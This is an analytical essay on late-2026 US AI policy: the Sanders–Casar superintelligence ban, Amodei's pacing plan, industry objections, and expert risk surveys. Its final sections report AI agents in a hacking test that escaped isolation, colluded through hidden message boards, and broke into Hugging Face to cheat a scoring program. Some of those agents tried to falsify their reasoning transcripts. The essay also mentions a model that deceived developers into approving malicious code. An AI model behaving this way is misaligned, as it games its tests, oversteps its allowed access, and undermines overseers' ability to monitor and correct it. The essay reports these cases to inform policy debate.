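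If no company could meet this standard today, work on stronger general systems would stop at once, much as it would under the Act's pause. Amodei would let companies continue unless a model reached a danger level without adequate safeguards, whereas under Aguirre's wording they would have to prove safety first. Marcus is therefore closer to Sanders on the pause than the title of his post suggests, and he objects mainly to making it permanent.

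### Pacing beside the Act

| | Amodei's plan | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A much stronger frontier model, or dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the pause; superintelligence or a precursor trait for the prohibitions |
| Length | 60 to 90 days for the wait, which an agency could extend; a block on training until safeguards improve | Until a new department has rules in place for the pause; permanent for the ban |
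| Who decides | A federal agency, model by model | Congress for the ban; the new department for charters and approvals |
| Penalty | The government blocks the model, and the company stays liable for harm it causes through carelessness | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |

Amodei's plan relies much more on the agency's judgment than the Act does. A timid or understaffed agency could let every model through, whereas under the Act the pause would stay in force if the department did nothing. The Act is safer in that respect if the danger is as great as Sanders believes, but it would do much more harm than Amodei's plan if the danger is smaller.

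Blocking a model prevents harm if officials act in time, but it does not punish a company that trained the model in secret. Ordinary liability does little to deter the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that destroys it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei says liability is not enough and companies also need regulation.

### Whether the companies would be writing their own rules

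One complaint at the launch of the Act was that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026). Terry raises a similar objection in the conservative magazine National Review, describing Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier developer (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

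Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can never fully align, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

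Karpf was writing in September, when Amodei was offering to let evaluators in voluntarily. The November plan partly addresses his objection, because the evaluators would be mandatory and the government could block a model. Other parts of the plan are also hard to explain as self-protection. Amodei wants a federal law to be "primarily" a minimum standard that states could exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability.

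Karpf's suspicion is still a good reason for Congress to get the details from someone other than frontier developers. The plan's effect would depend on what counts as a much stronger model, which organizations may test it and how good the safeguards must be. Frontier developers know more about these questions than legislators do, but each has an interest in rules that favor its own models.

### The earlier promises to halt

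Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did make the promises that Sanders's office accused them of ignoring, but all had conditions. Meta's 2025 policy applied only if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and Meta could not reduce the risk. OpenAI's policy of the same year required a halt only at its highest risk level, "Critical", until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

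Sanders does not name a model that had crossed the threshold in its developer's policy, so the charge that the companies broke their word is unproven. His statement that no company had taken "meaningful steps" also predates Anthropic's six-week delay, although people can disagree about how meaningful that delay is.

The better complaint is that a company can change a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Constantin reports that this autumn the company said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A few weeks later it announced a delay and a short wait, but no halt. This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but it doesn't favor the Act over Amodei's plan, because both would replace promises with law.

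### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime. In a simplified case where the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did,

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/*s*)

If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait sets the company back by about 37 days. Even if the model makes research ten times as fast, the delay is only about 67 days. The delays add up across generations, but in the doubling case it would take about ten generations to gain one extra year, and Amodei hopes for one or two.

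Lifland and his colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. They estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

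They estimate that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can begin training in January with better methods than it had in November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can therefore set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors even if it gains the world little time. The day before his announcement, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

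Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates, whom the company once counted as its closest allies. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can set an example of safety on the way, which encourages others to race too. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence on its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

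Lifland supports the waiting period as a first step but wants a longer one. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, which is closer to Sanders's position, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei hopes a year or two would be enough, but he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even his slowdown could use up that lead unless export controls held China back or China agreed to slow down too.

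## The case against a pause or a ban

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the government should slow AI, but many opponents of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act don't want it to slow AI at all. Some think Sanders considers the dangers of AI but not what people would lose by stopping it. Others doubt the danger, or distrust any agency strong enough to deal with it. The Trump administration agrees with much of this and prefers voluntary commitments, although it has also forced a company to withdraw its models.

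### Lost medicine, science and productivity

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters have included large technology companies. In a statement responding to the bill's announcement, he called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, make workers more productive, and lower costs for families. Castro wants safety research to continue alongside the development of stronger models, and he warned that a ban would give China an advantage.

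Castro contrasts benefits that are "already tangible" with dangers that mostly "remain speculative". The comparison is a little unfair, because the tangible benefits come from existing models, while a pause would delay the benefits of future models, and those benefits are also predictions. They are still safer predictions than extinction, since earlier generations of AI have been useful and none has wiped out humanity.

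A pause might delay discoveries like one announced two days before Sanders's speech. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack takes too much computing power to expose anyone's data today, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Engineers can replace a weak standard much more cheaply before billions of devices depend on it. If a pause had stopped Anthropic from training those models, the weakness might have stayed hidden for years, or someone with worse intentions might have found it first.

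A supporter of the Act would use the same discovery as evidence for a pause, because the next model might find a practical attack. In computer security, a pause delays useful and dangerous discoveries alike, but the two are easier to separate in some other fields. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, used less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger the Act's pause. Researchers could keep building specialized tools like it during a pause.

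The economic cost is harder to avoid, because it would continue after the pause ended. If advanced AI would raise economic growth, and a pause makes that faster growth start late, then roughly

annual loss ≈ boost to growth × length of the delay × size of the economy

If AI would raise American economic growth by one percentage point a year, a two-year delay would leave annual output about 2 percent lower. In an economy that produces about $30 trillion a year, that is a loss of about $600 billion a year until output catches up, if it ever does. Sanders rarely mentions costs of this kind, and they would fall partly on the working people he wants to protect.

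Sanders's supporters can reply that businesses have barely learned to use the models they already have, and that much of the growth would therefore come even during a pause. They can also object to Castro's description of the bill as a "sweeping ban on future advances", since Sanders and Casar intend the pause to last only until a regulator is "up and running". That description would be nearly accurate only if the pause lasted for years, which could easily happen.

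A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from discovery to approval, mostly because of trials in patients. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test, a two-year pause in AI progress might do patients little harm. But if they lack good candidates, the pause would also delay every later step by two years.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for doubting the danger in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society about as fast as people and institutions can change their habits. They still consider AI important, and count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

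Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will adopt AI more slowly than researchers improve it. Researchers may improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products with it, customers have to trust those products, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital wants evidence before it lets software make decisions about patients, and the law often requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give people time to notice and correct problems.

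Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that even a system that reasons very well can do little harm without access to money, machinery or other computers. Companies can't read their employees' minds, but they already limit what employees can do by restricting their permissions, monitoring them and requiring a second person's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar controls can work on AI. They also doubt that AI will greatly outdo trained people at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because the difficulty may come from the world's unpredictability rather than a lack of intelligence.

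They recommend resilience policies, which would strengthen software, banks and public services so that an AI failure or attack does less damage. They argue that restricting who may build AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave society more exposed if one of them failed. They also object to basing drastic policies on estimates of the chance of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no comparable record exists for superintelligence. On this view, it is pointless to ask whether a pause would lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percent, because nobody knows how to measure the reduction.

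That is a serious problem for anyone who treats Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as a measurement. But Congress has to judge the risk even if it refuses to name a number. If it lets companies continue, it is acting as though the risk is small enough to accept, and it has no better record to support that judgment.

A supporter of the Act would say that slow adoption offers no protection against the events Sanders fears, because they could begin inside a frontier developer. AI companies use their own new models for research immediately, whether or not hospitals and factories have adopted them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached the internet without anyone granting them access. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote their essay more than a year before that incident, could fairly answer that it was a failure of ordinary security and that the remedy is better security. But their argument depends on companies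 applying such controls well under commercial pressure.

The normal-technology view also weakens Castro's argument about costs. If slow adoption is holding AI back, companies could spend a two-year pause learning to use existing models and would lose much less than he fears. It is therefore difficult to believe both that AI's benefits will arrive slowly and that even a short pause would be very expensive.

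David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, expresses the same doubt more bluntly. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March.

### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks also called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. Economists use the phrase when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Airlines are a standard example. From 1938 to 1978, a federal board decided which companies could fly between American cities, and it never let a new airline join the major carriers. This protected the existing airlines from competition, and passengers paid higher fares as a result.

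Sacks argues that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The largest companies already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (July 2026) pointed out. Sacks also thinks the plan would be unworkable for the many small, custom models that businesses now use.

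Amodei had answered a version of this charge in August, when Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that the effect of regulation is "complicated" and depends on what the rules require. In the same post, which The Code reproduces, he noted that California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies below $500 million and that Anthropic supported it. He wants stricter tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones, which would help smaller companies catch up.

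An exemption for small developers largely meets Sacks's objection, but AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. A higher threshold would spare more small developers the cost of safety rules but leave more of their models uncovered.

The Act is more vulnerable to the charge than Amodei's plan, even though AI companies did not write the Act. A startup training its first advanced model would need the same charter and approvals as Google. During the pause, it could not train one, while established companies could presumably keep selling their existing models. In response to Sanders's speech, Chastain argued that Sanders's regulations could strengthen the monopolies he says he opposes.

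Supporters can reply that a pause would hurt the leading companies most, because investors value them largely for the models they are expected to build next. The precursor clause would also fall hardest on those companies, because they own the most capable models. The airline example also helps the sponsors in one respect. When Congress ended federal control of routes and fares in 1978, it kept the separate agency that inspects aircraft, and flying became cheaper and safer. A regulator can judge safety without deciding how many companies may compete, although the Act's charters would let officials do both.

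Libertarians object to the department itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) mocks the idea that saving humanity "naturally" requires a new Cabinet department. The more substantial worry is that officials have an incentive to be too cautious. They would be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster, but if they block one that would have helped to cure a disease, the patients never find out. The Act would also extend their power to research that no customer has yet seen.

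Officials do have an incentive to be too cautious, but that matters less if the possible disaster is irreversible, and Sanders would presumably accept some excess caution. Officials can also be too lenient, since an agency that depends on companies for its knowledge may come to share their views.

Some people on the left share the fear of regulatory capture but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Critics like these would prevent self-interested rules by having the public write them. That is also the best reply Sanders can give, since his bill would forbid something the largest AI companies are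 trying to build.

### What the Trump administration offers instead

The White House opposes a new AI regulator. Its proposal for federal AI legislation promotes innovation "without new regulatory bodies" and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). On 1 and 2 September, just before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, all members of the G20 group of major economies endorsed principles that advise governments to rely on existing regulators, Forkast reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

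The administration has mostly asked companies to cooperate rather than setting up a regulator. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to a model for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This access lets agencies look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and prepare their defenses. But the order covers only finished models, not training or a company's internal use.

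The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, while Sam Altman called it "very productive" after OpenAI got its model GPT-5.6 through.

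In June, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Amazon had earlier taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He was familiar with Anthropic's Mythos model because major banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research company FAR.AI, told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc".

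The episode complicates the argument against a new department. In June, officials already used the kind of wide discretion over AI that opponents fear, through improvised channels and a law written for exports. Supporters of the Act can argue that a department with published rules would treat companies more predictably. Opponents can reply that the export controls affected one company for a few weeks, while the Act would stop every company above its threshold for an unknown period.

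On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Five days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The Accord contained promises but no dates until 3 December, the day after Sanders's speech, when the task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) covered the agreement.

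By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Accord has no penalty for missing a date.

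Outside auditors would be an improvement if they got good access to the models and could publish what they found. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Companies also choose and pay the firms that check their accounts, which is partly why Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those firms, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies must hire auditors before settling the standards.

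Sacks thinks the companies need no new regulator because they can already restrain themselves. In September he told them that if they want to avoid superintelligence, they can simply agree among themselves not to make it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". But the companies might need that waiver to make such an agreement.

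Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. Europe is extending strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will have to show that the software was defective but not that the company was careless. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, and it requires no approval process. But Europe uses it in addition to regulating AI through its AI Act, and no lawsuit could compensate anyone for the catastrophe Sanders fears.

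Some of the companies have asked for more than voluntary rules. On 30 November, two months after Anthropic signed the Accord, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Supporters of the Act can cite both proposals as evidence that the Accord is too weak, though neither is a general pause.

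### How Trump's position changed during the fall

In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Trump had just called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He signed the Accord about two weeks later and announced the task force on 4 October. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

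Trump's language changed more than his policy did. He first denied the danger, then said the government could manage it, which at least allows debate about how. But he still opposed strong binding rules in November, and Giella reports that he was not worried about the outages Sanders cited in his speech.

### Responses to the speech

Sanders's speech drew few direct replies, and none from the White House, another senator or a leading AI company made the news in the days that followed. The task force's meeting on 3 December offered a clear alternative to what Sanders wanted, but it carried out an agreement from September, and there is no sign that his speech prompted it.

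Most of the response came from commentators. Chastain ridiculed the speech as "an old man yell at clouds" before making her argument about monopolies. Gioino, in a news report, compared it to declaring bankruptcy by shouting the word in a crowded office, though she also treated it as a preview of the Democrats' plans for 2027. Sanders had expected harsher criticism, and told the Senate that some people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress".

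Companies have probably stayed silent because they have little reason to attack a bill that is stuck in committee in the last weeks of a Congress, and doing so would bring it more attention. Support was equally scarce, although Curi notes that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who will become a senator for Michigan in January, has backed similar proposals.

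## How strong the evidence is that AI could escape human control

Sanders, Amodei and Sacks want different policies partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Sanders sees "a real possibility" that it will, Amodei thinks careful work could make the risk very small, and Sacks thinks people are panicking. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from what AI researchers believe, what existing models have done when things went wrong, and how well people can follow and check what models do.

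### What AI researchers believe

The latest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

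| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid future is closer to what Sanders fears, because a system that fits its description would come near the Act's definition of superintelligence. In that future, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century. Catastrophe in this sense overlaps with loss of control, but the two aren't the same, because the question also covers people who use AI to kill and leaves out a takeover in which few people die. The 10 percent isn't an estimate of extinction risk either, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would count.

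Much depends on which future is more likely. Another survey that spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, found that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, expected this by 2028. If AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, as Amodei says, the table's bottom row deserves more weight than it did when the experts answered. Those experts also answered about a month before the July incident.

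The best evidence of how much AI researchers disagree about this risk comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The organizers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

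To see how the median and the mean can be so far apart, suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. Their median is 5 percent, their mean is 16.3 percent, and four of the ten give at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. One newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, and another that 40 percent of researchers see a significant chance of catastrophe. In the actual survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

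The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. The mean is more useful for deciding what to do. Someone who didn't know which of the ten to believe, and so gave each an equal chance of being right, would have to put the risk at the mean, 16.3 percent. But the mean depends heavily on a minority of very high answers, which may be wrong.

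The choice of figure matters less to Sanders's case than it seems. By the earlier arithmetic about lives saved and lost, a two-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.15 percentage points, which is 3 percent of a 5 percent risk. Even the lower figure is therefore "significant" enough to matter to Congress, if a pause would remove some of the danger.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Another random group of respondents in the survey answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted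 themselves, but the result suggests that many researchers do not have a firm number in mind. The problem is worse outside surveys. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society.

Critics also object that worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took the perspective of people who expect doom (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). AI Impacts, which runs the survey, guesses from a tiny informal poll that such objections could explain about a tenth of the refusals, or 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of those people would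 have answered zero, and the other non-respondents think like those who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5 percent.

Another good answer to the critics from AI Impacts is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so committed worriers did not produce the result. But this also makes the survey less authoritative. A researcher who publishes on image recognition and has hardly thought about superintelligence knows more about AI than most voters, but may not know much more about this question.

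A University College London survey built on an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", gave a very different impression of researchers' views. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent named existential risk and 4.0 percent named alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human wishes). Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent. Karanam presents this as a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But only 4 percent of those invited took part, according to AI Impacts, and respondents were asked for their greatest worry, not every serious one. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction at some distant date could easily be more worried about disinformation this year. The survey is good evidence that extinction does not dominate researchers' thoughts, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

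AI models' answers vary much less than people's. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 models in November 2026, the median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. 88 percent of the answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including the results of published surveys. They should therefore be treated as almost no evidence of danger, but a voter who asks a chatbot could conclude that experts agree.

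The surveys show that more than a fringe of AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. They don't help much in judging whether that risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, because no respondent has a record of predicting events like this. The observed behavior of existing models is more reliable evidence.

### The July incident

The incident that Sanders cites most often became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

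OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and tried to keep the models off the open internet. The models reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI described them as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

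OpenAI then gave three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, access to its records for a total of six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task without supervision. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

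OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat. Together, the agents looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. They divided up the work, and some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Much of the effort was pointless, because they were trying to get around a check that, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never put in place. A simpler cheat they had found within hours would have worked.

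Sanders's press release of 3 September is broadly accurate about the incident but gets some details wrong. His office wrote that more than 1,000 agents had worked out how to access the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break OpenAI's restrictions. The number of messages is right, but "more than 1,000" matches the number of agents that communicated, while the investigators counted about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. The release also lists "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" among the messages, but the investigators found that line in an agent's private reasoning, which it did not send to anyone.

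The release's claim that OpenAI took "nearly two weeks to discover this breach" is harder to check. According to a timeline by the security company Rescana, the agents first tried to break out on 9 July, Hugging Face stopped them on 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence in its own logs on 18 or 19 July, nine or ten days after the first attempt. OpenAI's announcement came on 21 July, twelve days after that attempt, so "nearly two weeks" may have been measured to that date.

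OpenAI says its security team found the activity internally. But according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Reuters' sources said the company didn't know about the attack until it was over, and reportedly not until Hugging Face published its disclosure. Both accounts could be true if the disclosure prompted OpenAI's team to search its logs. Either way, Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI did, which matters more than the exact number of days.

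The release doesn't mention that OpenAI had tried and failed to stop its agents from passing messages before the attack, a fact that would have helped Sanders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and removed the agents' means of sending them after an internal security incident on 4 July. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate, and the attack followed. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, notes that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May.

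Accounts of the incident also differ on how many agents took part. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* refers to two agents and more than 17,600 hacking actions. It seems to count the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal one, while Wijk and colleagues counted the running copies. The internal model carried out most of the activity, and Greenblatt estimates Sol's share at roughly 5 percent.

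The damage was limited. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services. It shut down and encrypted the internal model. In an August letter, Sanders called the hack "a clear violation of federal law." That claim is too confident, because the main federal law on computer crime punishes people who break in intentionally, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

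This was a loss of control only in a loose sense, since people stopped the agents and repaired the damage. It also happened in a hacking test with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack, but the outside investigators did not assess those protections. The conclusion also offers limited reassurance, because developers test their strongest models internally before releasing them, sometimes without those protections.

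The incident still counts against the view that ordinary security is enough. OpenAI had isolated the agents, restricted their access and tried to stop them from communicating. People who see AI as a normal technology recommend these kinds of controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

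### Other incidents and the November outages

Anthropic soon disclosed that one of its models had tried to deceive real software developers into approving malicious code, and Meta became the third company in two weeks to admit that a model had gone rogue, TechSpot reports. METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's incident was therefore one of many, though it was much larger than most.

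Nobody can yet calculate a rate from these cases because companies run enormous numbers of agents, choose which incidents to disclose, and may overlook some. Dozens of incidents could mean that models misbehave very rarely or that developers seldom catch them. METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind the agents' behavior. Such records would show whether the problem grows or shrinks as models improve.

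The November outages are much weaker evidence, because their effects are established but their cause is not. They disrupted banking, air travel and email, and also affected an internal communications system at the National Security Agency, according to Giella. Giella's article links to a report that the Department of Homeland Security thought AI could be responsible. The administration's denial of major coordinated cyberattacks does not rule out a smaller attack, or several unrelated ones. Members of Congress want President Trump to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era panel that investigated serious breaches, so that an independent body can determine the cause.

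Sanders said only that the outages might be the beginning of something worse, so he did not misstate the facts. But even if investigators found that hackers had used AI, that would show only that people had misused a tool that did what they asked. Such a finding would support stronger cyber defenses, and perhaps limits on models that are good at hacking. The outages would support his fear of losing control only if investigators found that an AI system had caused one without anyone telling it to.

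### Whether developers can see what a model intends

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives people a chance to see what a model is trying to do. The July investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and explained why they were joining it anyway. Greenblatt reports that the agents seemed motivated mostly to fool the scoring program and only rarely to deceive humans.

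The evidence was not entirely reliable, however. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, though these were all small tests and easy to spot. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. People will increasingly have to supervise AI this way, because no human team can read everything that thousands of agents write in a week.

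The July incident is evidence about what the agents were inclined to do, because OpenAI had told them to hack but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or work together. Their written reasoning made their behavior fairly easy to understand afterward. A future model with the same inclination but less visible reasoning could do the same thing, and investigators might not be able to tell why.

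OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. That is sensible today, but it works only while models write out the reasoning that matters and cannot alter the record. The July agents were already looking for ways to alter it. Monitoring could be much less effective in a few years, which gives Amodei a reason to want more time for research.

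### Whether AI can improve itself

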